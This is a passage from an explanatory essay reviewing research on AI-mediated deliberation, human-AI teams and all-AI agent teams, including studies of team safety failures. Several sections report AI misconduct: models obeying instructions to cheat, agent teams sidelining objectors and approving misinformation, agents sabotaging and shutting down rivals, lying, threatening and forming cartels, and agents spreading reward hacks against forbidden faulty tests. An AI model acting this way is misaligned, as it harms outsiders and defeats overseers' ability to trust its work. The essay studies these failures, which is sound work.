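The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because it was already high. But one type of facilitator reduced the Global Fund for Women's average share by 5.5 percentage points, and another reduced it by 3.8. An even split would have given each charity about 33%. Judging from the transcripts, the shares most likely fell because the facilitators kept repeating unusual proposals, which made those proposals seem more important. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance,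 so the result needs to be replicated. Nobody seems to have intended to take money from a women's charity, but an operator who wanted to could use the same method.

Participants liked the facilitators anyway, and many said the AI made sure everyone was heard. But people's shares of the conversation were no more equal than before, and the three people together sent about 14 messages instead of 15. Participants' opinions may therefore be a poor measure of whether a mediator was fair.

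Steering might harm minorities most. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test with 3,000 written opinions on ten social questions, in which language models' summaries tended to under-represent minority views. The Habermas Machine did the opposite in small groups, after special training and a round of criticism, so this problem seems avoidable if someone checks for it.

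*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes comparing an AI system's influence on people's views with that of a deliberative poll, in which participants hear balanced evidence and argue with each other. If the AI moves people's views in the opposite direction from the poll, someone should investigate. The AI could still be right, if it gave people better information than the poll did.

Some forms of AI help also seem not to change people's opinions. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in an online political argument an assistant that suggested rewordings of their messages, which they could use, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy.

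### Making mediators easier to check

Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing people the machine's predictions of their preferences and letting them correct mistakes. This would especially help people whose dialect or way of writing the machine misreads, but it wouldn't reveal drafts that the machine never wrote or that someone removed. A group could also compare results from two companies' mediators, but the earlier experiments on voting showed that models from different companies share many errors.

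For larger groups, they suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. Participants could check their own table's statement and see what happened to it at later stages, which would be much easier than checking a summary of a thousand opinions.

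But minority views can get lost between stages. If 30% of residents hold a view and sit at random, they will be a majority at only about 5% of the tables. A system that passed on only each table's majority view would almost eliminate theirs at the first stage. Conversational swarms, which also use language models to carry points between small groups, could lose minority views in a similar way.

The designers also admit that the machine depends on people stating their views honestly. Someone who wants a moderate tax rise might demand an extreme one to push the statement in that direction, and people who use the machine repeatedly could learn which exaggerations work. Tessler and his coauthors call for researchers to try to manipulate it before anyone uses it for real decisions. They don't know whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real.

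### Sending an AI instead

Even with a fast mediator, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. The system could include people who have no time for meetings, but they would give up the chance to learn from others and change their own minds.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If those people stay away, even a fair mediator will produce agreement among an unrepresentative group.

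AI representatives may also agree with each other too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used AI agents to recreate 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. Each agent started with the answer one person had given before the discussion. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full agreement, depending on how Shao counted people who never posted or changed their answers. In the closest comparisons, the rate for AI groups was 34 to 44 percentage points higher. Whether the AI groups agreed did not indicate whether they had solved the puzzle.

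## Groups that mix people and AI

An AI mediator helps people reach their own decision, but in many groups AI systems now make some of the judgments and decisions. A doctor and a program may read the same scan, and an employee may send an AI agent to bargain with a supplier. Adding AI systems can change how well a group performs. It can also change how the people in it treat one another, which matters at least as much for their good.

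### When a mixed group beats its best member

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether scans show disease. The doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI system 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 56% of scans and both wrong on 6%, so at least one will be right on 94%.

How close the pair gets to 94% depends on how it settles the 38% of scans on which the doctor and the AI disagree. The AI is right on 24 of those 38 percentage points and the doctor on the other 14. If the pair always follows the AI, it scores 80%. If it settles disagreements by coin toss, it scores 75%, which is worse than the AI alone. But if it sides with the AI in 80% of the cases where the AI is right, and with the doctor in half of the cases where she is right, it scores 56 + 19.2 + 7 = 82.2%.

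Researchers call it complementarity when a mixed group does better than either its people or its machines would alone. The people and machines have to make different errors, because a doctor who is right only when the AI is also right adds nothing. The group also needs some way to tell whom to believe.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

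When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one team's experiments, which used the same design for several tasks, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her coauthors suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, whereas people who do little better than guessing have no good basis for overruling the AI.

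Combinations of people and AI did worst on decisions. They seemed to do better on creative tasks such as writing, but only 34 results involved such tasks, and the gain could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no significant difference.

The AI systems in these experiments are now very old. But if the pattern still holds, better AI makes complementarity harder to achieve, because people alone outperform AI on fewer tasks.

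### Asking people before they see the AI's answer

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this arrangement with one in which a person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the group accepts their answer, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

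Adding a second doctor who is also right 70% of the time to the doctor and AI described above would raise accuracy to 82.6%, if all three make unrelated errors. If the people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, the same procedure would be only 66% accurate, so the group would do better to follow the AI.

Berger and his coauthors tried the procedure on ten existing datasets, which covered over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people about matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether a defendant would be arrested again. It was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

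| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person advised by the AI | Second person breaking the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer matched the AI's | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejected the AI's | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. The tiebreakers accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but the AI was right 77% of the time, so the group gained more than it lost. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In the data sets where advised people did worse than the AI alone, it narrowed the gap.

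AI advice can also lead people to abandon correct answers, as happened with some physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026). But it can make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), AI help during cancer diagnosis reduced a measure of similarity between people's errors from 47.1 to 25.7.

### Doctors and language models

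The best evidence for complementarity comes from medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written descriptions of patients and 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, and gave the same descriptions to five language models. To combine the lists, they gave a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. They weighted each model's points by its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and gave all the physicians the same weight.

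The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians, but adding even one physician improved the result. Mixed groups beat individual physicians, single models, and groups made up only of physicians or only of models, because people and models made different errors. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30–38% of the time. Models tend to make the same errors as each other, as the earlier voting experiments showed, so a physician can catch a diagnosis that a sixth model may also miss.

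Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes these groups as simulations, in which researchers combined answers that people and models had given separately. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were much weaker than those of late 2026, and the newer models may leave fewer mistakes for physicians to catch.

The weights are a more lasting limitation. Zöller and his coauthors could calculate them because they had the correct diagnoses for thousands of cases, but a town deciding whether to close its hospital has no correct answers to calculate them from.

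### Searching together

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied groups whose members built on each other's work. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "satellite", and each guess was scored by how close it was in meaning to that word. After ten guesses, another player took over, knowing only the best guess so far and its score. Each game had ten rounds, and each kind of group played 200 games.

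Groups that mixed people with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model had an average best score of 87.8 per round, compared with 65.3 for groups of only Gemini players. (The hidden word would have scored about 202.) Groups of only people scored in between, though they caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds.

Gemini got stuck in the AI-only groups because, in 99% of rounds, it mostly tried words close to the previous player's best guess, even if that guess was poor. People were more willing to try something unrelated when the guess looked bad. The AI players did much better when people were there to move the search elsewhere, while the people scored about the same as they did without AI. Mixing Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 raised the score only to 72.8. The task is narrow, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model from 2025, so stronger models might not need people's help.

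An older experiment reversed the roles, with machines adding the variety. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis placed people in networks of 20 and asked each to pick a colour that differed from their neighbours' colours, which were the only ones they could see. A network could get stuck when everyone had made the best choice available but two neighbours still had the same colour, because fixing this required someone elsewhere to make a move that looked like a mistake. Shirado and Christakis replaced three people in some networks with simple bots. When the bots were in central positions and chose at random about 10% of the time, the typical network solved the problem in less than half the time.

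The bots did not understand the problem. Their random moves helped because everyone wanted the same outcome and the difficulty was finding it. Such moves would not help settle a conflict over who should pay for a dam.

### How people treat AI players

When interests conflict, people often treat machines worse than they treat each other. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) calls this the machine penalty. People cooperate less with a partner they believe is artificial, are more willing to exploit it and feel less guilty about doing so. An earlier survey of more than 90 experiments, cited in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, also found that people tended to be more selfish when computer players were present.

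People cooperate less with bots largely because they know their partner is a bot. In a 2019 experiment led by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko, people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and the researchers sometimes misinformed them about which it was. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the partners knew they were playing a bot.

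Exploiting a machine can harm a person, because the machine is usually acting for someone. Suppose one of the four players in the public goods game described earlier sends an AI that always contributes all 20 tokens. If the other three contribute nothing, they each end up with 28 tokens and the AI's owner gets 8. If everyone had contributed all 20, each would have had 32.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) studied two-person games in which ChatGPT made decisions for some players, and those players received the money. Partners who knew that ChatGPT was deciding were less fair, trusting and cooperative. When players didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, average payoffs were as high as in games between people (0.71 compared with 0.69 on the study's scale). Players who could secretly hand decisions to ChatGPT did so 41% of the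 time.

People in groups that admit AI members have good reasons to want to know when they are dealing with a machine, but telling them may reduce cooperation. Rewards and punishments may be a partial solution. In a 2025 experiment by Kinga Makovi and colleagues, they reduced people's bias against partners they assumed to be machines.

AI can also raise cooperation without being a player. In a 2023 experiment by Kevin McKee and colleagues, an AI planner increased cooperation by changing which people in a network interacted. This gave the planner a lot of power, since one badly chosen goal would have affected everyone in the network.

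The AI players may not be generous either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models often free ride when they play only with each other. Even generous AI players could have unwelcome effects over time. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) examines in theory how moral AI players change what different kinds of people earn. If selfish people prosper, their share of the population can grow even though nobody's values have changed. An AI that helps everyone may therefore have very different effects from one that helps only people who cooperate.

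### Having a machine do the lying

People also behave differently when an AI acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die ten times in private and paid them one cent for each point reported. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine that reported for them.

| How people reported their rolls | Share who chose honest reports |
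|---|---|
| Reporting the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for what to report after each roll | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People asked for lies more often when they could ask less explicitly. Köbis and his coauthors think a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to see themselves as cheats. Some of the drop in honesty may be due to how it was measured, since any dial setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. But the results were nearly the same in a second study, where people could choose whether to use the machine.

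In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human assistant and an AI. They didn't ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than the human. But about half of the human assistants told to cheat as much as possible refused, although they would have earned more by obeying, while GPT-4 and the three other language models tested overwhelmingly complied.

A fourth study used a tax game, in which cheating also hurt others. The models obeyed instructions to cheat less often than they had with dice, but obeying was still their most common response, according to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*. The most effective safeguard was a strongly worded ban on the particular kind of cheating in the user's own message. It is also the hardest to apply widely, because someone has to anticipate each kind of cheating and add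 the ban. Newer models may refuse more often.

People who refuse to take part in a group's wrongdoing help protect outsiders. A price-fixing cartel needs staff who will go along with it, and any of them might refuse or tell the authorities. Köbis and his coauthors mention a rental pricing algorithm that took part in unlawful price fixing, apparently without anyone having to agree on a price in person. Hillis's worry about software that enforces senseless policies also applies here, because replacing employees with obedient AI agents removes people who might have refused.

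AI can also influence people's honesty by giving advice. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), advice to lie from an early language model made people lie more, even when they knew a machine had written it, but advice to be honest had no effect. Delegation can also have good effects. In the 2022 experiment on the collective risk dilemma, a game in which a group must raise enough money together or risk losing what its members kept, people behaved more generously when artificial agents played for them. An agent can hold people to a generous plan or hide a selfish one, depending on the game's incentives and how people give their instructions.

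### Who checks the AI?

A person can also harm a mixed group without cheating, by trusting the AI too much. Suppose ten analysts each use AI to draft one part of a joint report. Checking a part takes three hours. An unchecked part has errors that take ten hours to fix, and the ten analysts share that work equally. An analyst who doesn't check saves three hours and spends only one more hour fixing errors, so each is better off not checking. But if nobody checks, each spends ten hours fixing errors instead of three hours checking.

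In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma that could end in three ways. In the worst, careful people stop checking because they can't keep pace with colleagues who accept whatever the AI produces. Errors then spread, and people gradually lose the skill to notice them. In the second, a minority keeps checking because they care about understanding or accuracy. In the third, employers and other institutions require people to disclose their use of AI, say where information came from and submit to audits.

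The paper contains no data, so it can't show how common each outcome is. The dilemma also doesn't apply to every task. In the example, checking a part is worthwhile for the group if leaving it unchecked causes more than three hours of work on average, but for the analyst only if that average exceeds 30 hours. As AI becomes more accurate, the expected work from leaving a part unchecked will fall below three hours for many tasks, and checking them won't be worthwhile for anyone. But a group that has stopped checking can't reliably tell whether it has reached that point.

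This kind of free riding is hard to punish because a report that someone has checked can look exactly like one that nobody has. Ostrom's irrigators, by contrast, could walk along a canal and see who had cleared their stretch. Hila adds that AI companies can profit from making answers sound trustworthy rather than making them easy to verify. The procedure that Berger and colleagues tested avoids part of the problem by making people commit to an answer before they can copy the machine's.

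### Trust, influence and sameness

Two 2026 reviews of research on mixed groups agree that people rely on AI too much in some situations and too little in others, and that how much they rely on it can differ from how much they trust it. Yasseri and colleagues point out that employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice without accepting that it should give them orders.

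In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) suggest that a few AI members can help a group but too many can harm it. When people become the minority, they trust the group less, understand less of what it is doing, and perform worse. The medical study, in which one physician and five models did well together, doesn't contradict this, because the physician never had to work with the models. Hemmatian and his coauthors warn that many of their claims about mixed groups are conjectures and that much of the evidence comes from small, short experiments.

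An AI member's influence depends as much on the group's rules as on the AI's abilities. Yasseri and colleagues imagine a system that recommends who should do which work. In one office, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides. In another, each recommendation takes effect unless an employee justifies overriding it. The same software has far more power in the second office. Copying can also increase influence, because someone who can run a hundred copies of an agent can outweigh everyone else if the group counts all contributions equally.

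There is good evidence that AI can make ideas more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, AI suggestions improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Mixed groups may resist this better than groups of AI alone. In a 2025 experiment led by Shota Shiiku, groups passed creative writing along a network. The AI groups did better at first, but their work became less varied over time, while the mixed groups improved and eventually produced more varied work. Li and colleagues also found that people used a wider range of words when playing alongside AI than when playing only with other people. Nobody yet knows whether this variety will last over years, when people may have learned to write from the same few models.

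### What happens to the people

Most of this research measures how well groups do at tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed outcomes such as accuracy, error and quality. Hemmatian and colleagues recommend that future experiments track accuracy, originality, agreement and how well people's trust matches the AI's reliability, among other measures, but none of these shows whether members end up better off. Studies that follow members' pay, skills, health or say in decisions seem to be rare. Economic games come closest because they record what each person earns, but they usually involve small sums and last less than an hour.

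In medicine, greater accuracy mostly benefits patients, who aren't members of the group. The physicians might benefit too, or they might become tiebreakers for a machine and lose their skills. Measuring diagnostic accuracy wouldn't show which of these had happened.

One experiment shows AI changing how members treat each other. In 2023, Shirado and colleagues had pairs of people remotely drive small robotic vehicles in a task where they repeatedly had to give way to one another. Drivers were less likely to take turns giving way when the vehicles had automatic steering assistance, and they remained less likely to after the researchers switched it off.

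## Teams and populations made only of AI agents

Some groups consist only of AI agents. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic expects AI agents to run some institutions by themselves, wherever the agents are faster or cheaper than people.

These groups also allow a direct test of whether good members make a good group. Researchers can copy an AI model, have the copies work as a team, and compare the result with what a single copy does alone. They can also rerun the same team many times, and neither is possible with people. Because every member has the same training, a consistent difference between the team and a single agent must come from how the team works. The members are programs, so most of these experiments measure the team's effects on the client who gave it the task and on outsiders, rather than on the members.

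### Better for the client, worse for outsiders

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams made of copies of the same model. In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as business consultants in scenarios drawn from cases in which an American federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and raise its profits. The mortgage lender Countrywide Financial had once done this through discriminatory lending.

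In the consulting teams, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent got the same request and a list of the roles, and had to imagine the team's discussion before writing anything.

In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One system was to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

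With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse at following the developer's rules. Language models graded each consulting proposal from 1 to 7, using criteria from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average, partly because they refused to write a proposal more often and a refusal counted as a perfect score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. For a client that wanted to expand a social media business, single agents averaged 6.53 and teams 3.41.

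Human raters read 74 of the proposals without knowing where each came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, a smaller gap than the AI grader's 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were ordinary people rather than ethicists, but they also scored single agents higher, so the gap is unlikely to be just a quirk of the AI grader.

The clients got more of what they asked for, but borrowers, patients and readers got less protection. A team can therefore serve its principal better than a single agent would and still be worse for everyone else, as with the price-fixing builders described earlier.

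### How a team loses a rule its members would follow

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what had gone wrong. A manager first splits up the task, giving one agent the financial projections, another the web search, and a third the final text. A concern about the whole task, such as whether the plan would cheat borrowers, isn't part of any one agent's assignment, so it tends to be overlooked unless the manager includes it in each agent's instructions. Agents with broad roles did raise ethical concerns, but agents with narrow roles completed their part without considering them.

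In the news task, most single agents built products that combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while most teams built products that used only a language model.

Some agents objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The agent that assembled the proposal heard mainly from agents willing to help, so it rarely refused the job.

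Suppose a single agent would refuse a harmful request 90% of the time. If 11 such agents decide independently, and one willing agent is enough for the team to go ahead, the team will refuse only 31% of the time (0.9¹¹). Copies of one model don't decide independently, so their refusal rate would fall less. But a team that can work around its objectors will still tend to refuse less often than its members would alone. By contrast, a single juror can block a verdict that must be unanimous.

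Review by other agents didn't make up for this. In one run of the news task, an agent planned to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a teammate for approval. The teammate had written a more balanced system, but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied these failures in more detail in *Aligning AI Teams*. In their team of nine agents, a manager divided the sepsis task into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders couldn't message one another.

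The team had two goals that it could not both meet, so the agents had to decide which mattered more. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people, so even a system with perfect diagnosis would leave half the sepsis cases untreated.

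Teams caught fewer cases than single agents, but the size of the drop varied greatly by model. It was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview (about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients), 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five, but greater ability didn't always mean a larger drop. On the news task, its safety score fell by only 3 points, while the others' fell by 12 to 17. Operators can't predict how a team will behave on one task from tests of the model alone or of a team on a different task.

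Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave to others a problem they would have fixed if alone. In a 1968 study of this tendency in people, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people could hear it too.

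A victim isn't necessarily worse off when each bystander is less likely to help. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one will help is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. Copies of an AI model don't have this protection, because if one copy assumes that checking the finished system is someone else's job, the rest probably will too. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

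To look for diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model check the transcripts of each run for whether any agent had tested the complete sepsis system, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm but decided that it was outside their assigned part. Staying within an assigned part can be sensible, because an agent that rewrites others' work without permission is dangerous in a different way. But if every agent does this, none takes responsibility for the whole system.

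The researchers then estimated how much of the difference in safety would remain if teams and single agents had tested, noticed and fixed problems equally often. The table compares several arrangements with the ordinary team, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Extra left after allowing for the three behaviours | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points | 84% |
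| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points | 62% |

This kind of analysis can't prove that missing checks caused the missed cases. Most of the reduction for single agents comes from the last behaviour, trying to fix the harm, which is closely tied to the result it is supposed to explain. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Experiments that changed who was responsible provide better evidence.

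### Why a safety lead worked and peer review didn't

The researchers tried three kinds of peer review, in which each coder had a dedicated reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. They also repeated all three with instructions to test the whole system for safety. None of these versions reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

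A coder's part can do exactly what the manager asked while the complete system sends sick patients home, so a reviewer who looks only at that part finds nothing to reject. Review can also make coders less careful if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. It is less clear why the safety instructions didn't help, but a likely reason is that several reviewers still shared the job and none had the final say over the finished system.

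The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file, including those written by other coders. This worked well for some models but unevenly for others.

The most reliable arrangement added a written specification. Before dividing the task, the manager wrote down what the whole system had to do to be safe, and gave this document to every coder, who would otherwise have seen only its own part. The document alone hardly changed how often agents tested the system, but it seems to have made them more cautious. The lead and the document solve different problems, which is probably why they worked best together.

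With both in place, teams caught about as many sepsis cases as single agents, even in the worst tenth of runs. On the news task, teams scored within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command alone raised teams' scores above the single agent's, and adding the document raised them further.

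These changes work by letting one agent see the whole task, as an agent working alone does from the start. A safety lead that is a copy of its teammates will share their blind spots, so the method can return the team to the underlying model's standards but can't be expected to correct flaws in those standards.

### Tasks that force a choice

Both studies used tasks in which safety and profit conflict, and in the sepsis and news tasks of Srinivasan and colleagues, no system could meet both goals. Such tasks make differences between teams and single agents easy to see, but they don't show how often teams would cause harm in ordinary work, where a careful design can often satisfy everyone. The researchers also treated the single agent's choice as the right one. A hospital with a fixed budget might reasonably disagree, because money spent treating healthy people for sepsis can't be spent on other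 patients.

Shen and colleagues found no such general gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. This is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. When judged by OpenAI's published rules instead of Anthropic's, teams did worse than single agents in some scenarios but not in most.

Replacing Claude Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5 also reduced the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. On the news task, Opus 4.5 was more cautious both alone and in teams, so the gap stayed at 0.14. The later results for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview suggest that this improvement wasn't the start of a steady trend, although the teams in that study were organised differently.

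A team's structure doesn't seem to matter much. Shen and colleagues tested 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents with different hierarchies, roles and connections, and none of these differences changed the results much. Having fewer agents with instructions to ignore ethics made the proposals more ethical but somewhat less profitable.

Most of these teams at least shared a goal. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents slightly different goals for the same code, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and often escalated to sabotage. In a simulated vending-machine business, Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. According to Anderson, this stopped when Anthropic left out training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents.

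### When a majority tips a population

Agents can lead one another away from what each would choose alone, even without a manager or a division of labour. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of 50 copies of a model. Each agent supported one of two options, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others supported, and asked it to choose. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons.

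One formula fitted the choices of almost all the models on almost all the topics:

probability of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, so it runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's built-in bias towards A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between −1 and 1. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet line up with each other.

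Suppose β is 2. The table shows how likely an agent is to choose A if it has a weak bias towards A (h = 0.1) or a strong one (h = 0.3).

| Share now supporting A | Chance of choosing A, weak bias | Chance of choosing A, strong bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% |

Support for A grows when an agent's chance of choosing A is higher than A's current share. With the weak bias, this happens only when A's share is above about 40%. Below that, the group tends to settle on B, even though every agent leans towards A. With the strong bias, support for A grows from any starting point.

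In general, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members are biased against only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this limit is about 0.27, which lies between the two biases in the table.

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided came to favour gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. When only 10% of the agents started in favour of self-identification, almost every group came to favour classification by biological sex instead. But groups of the same model always came to favour renewable energy, however many agents started in favour of fossil fuels, and the starting split didn't change which side groups of Llama 3.1 8B took on the gender question. The researchers estimated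 that groups could get stuck on the opinion they wouldn't reach from an even split for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with a version of ChatGPT.

Stubborn agents can have a lasting effect on a group even after they are removed. When the researchers added 35 agents that always opposed self-identification to a group of 50 and then removed them, the group kept its new position. But even 225 stubborn agents couldn't permanently turn a group against renewable energy. In some cases, though, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to change its position.

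De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would have chosen if its members had started evenly split. A group can be misaligned in this sense without acting against people's wishes, and some of the pairs of options, such as cats and dogs, have no right answer. The agents' only information was a list of other agents' opinions. Agents with evidence, time to reason and a task to finish might resist a majority better. Conformity can also help, since a well-behaved majority can correct a badly behaved agent.

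Other experiments support the point that a group's behaviour can't be predicted from its members alone. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), interaction in a simple coordination game can strengthen the biases of individual models, override them or create new ones, depending on group size. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, ran groups of ten agents and varied how many had instructions to behave ethically. Groups with more of these agents behaved better in English but worse in Japanese. The reversal depended on the model, so it may not be a general effect of the language.

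Good members may not be enough to make a good group, but the members' values still matter a great deal. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few experiments that measured how the members themselves fared. It simulated a community of 25 agents, run on the 2024 model GPT-4o, that had to work in shared factories and consume resources every day to stay in the simulation. When the researchers instructed all the agents to disregard benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. Giving only about a quarter of them this instruction was enough to cause an abrupt change.

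### Cheating between teammates

Agents can also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how it spreads, using six commercial models and a total of 20,111 agents across 17 experiments.

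Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade trying to get around the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. In most of the experiments, all the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of them cheated when they worked alone.

Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In tests of other models, a single accepted cheat in the record also made cheating more common. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 86% cheated after seeing one, compared with 9% otherwise, and among gpt-5.6-terra agents the figures were 58% and 17%.

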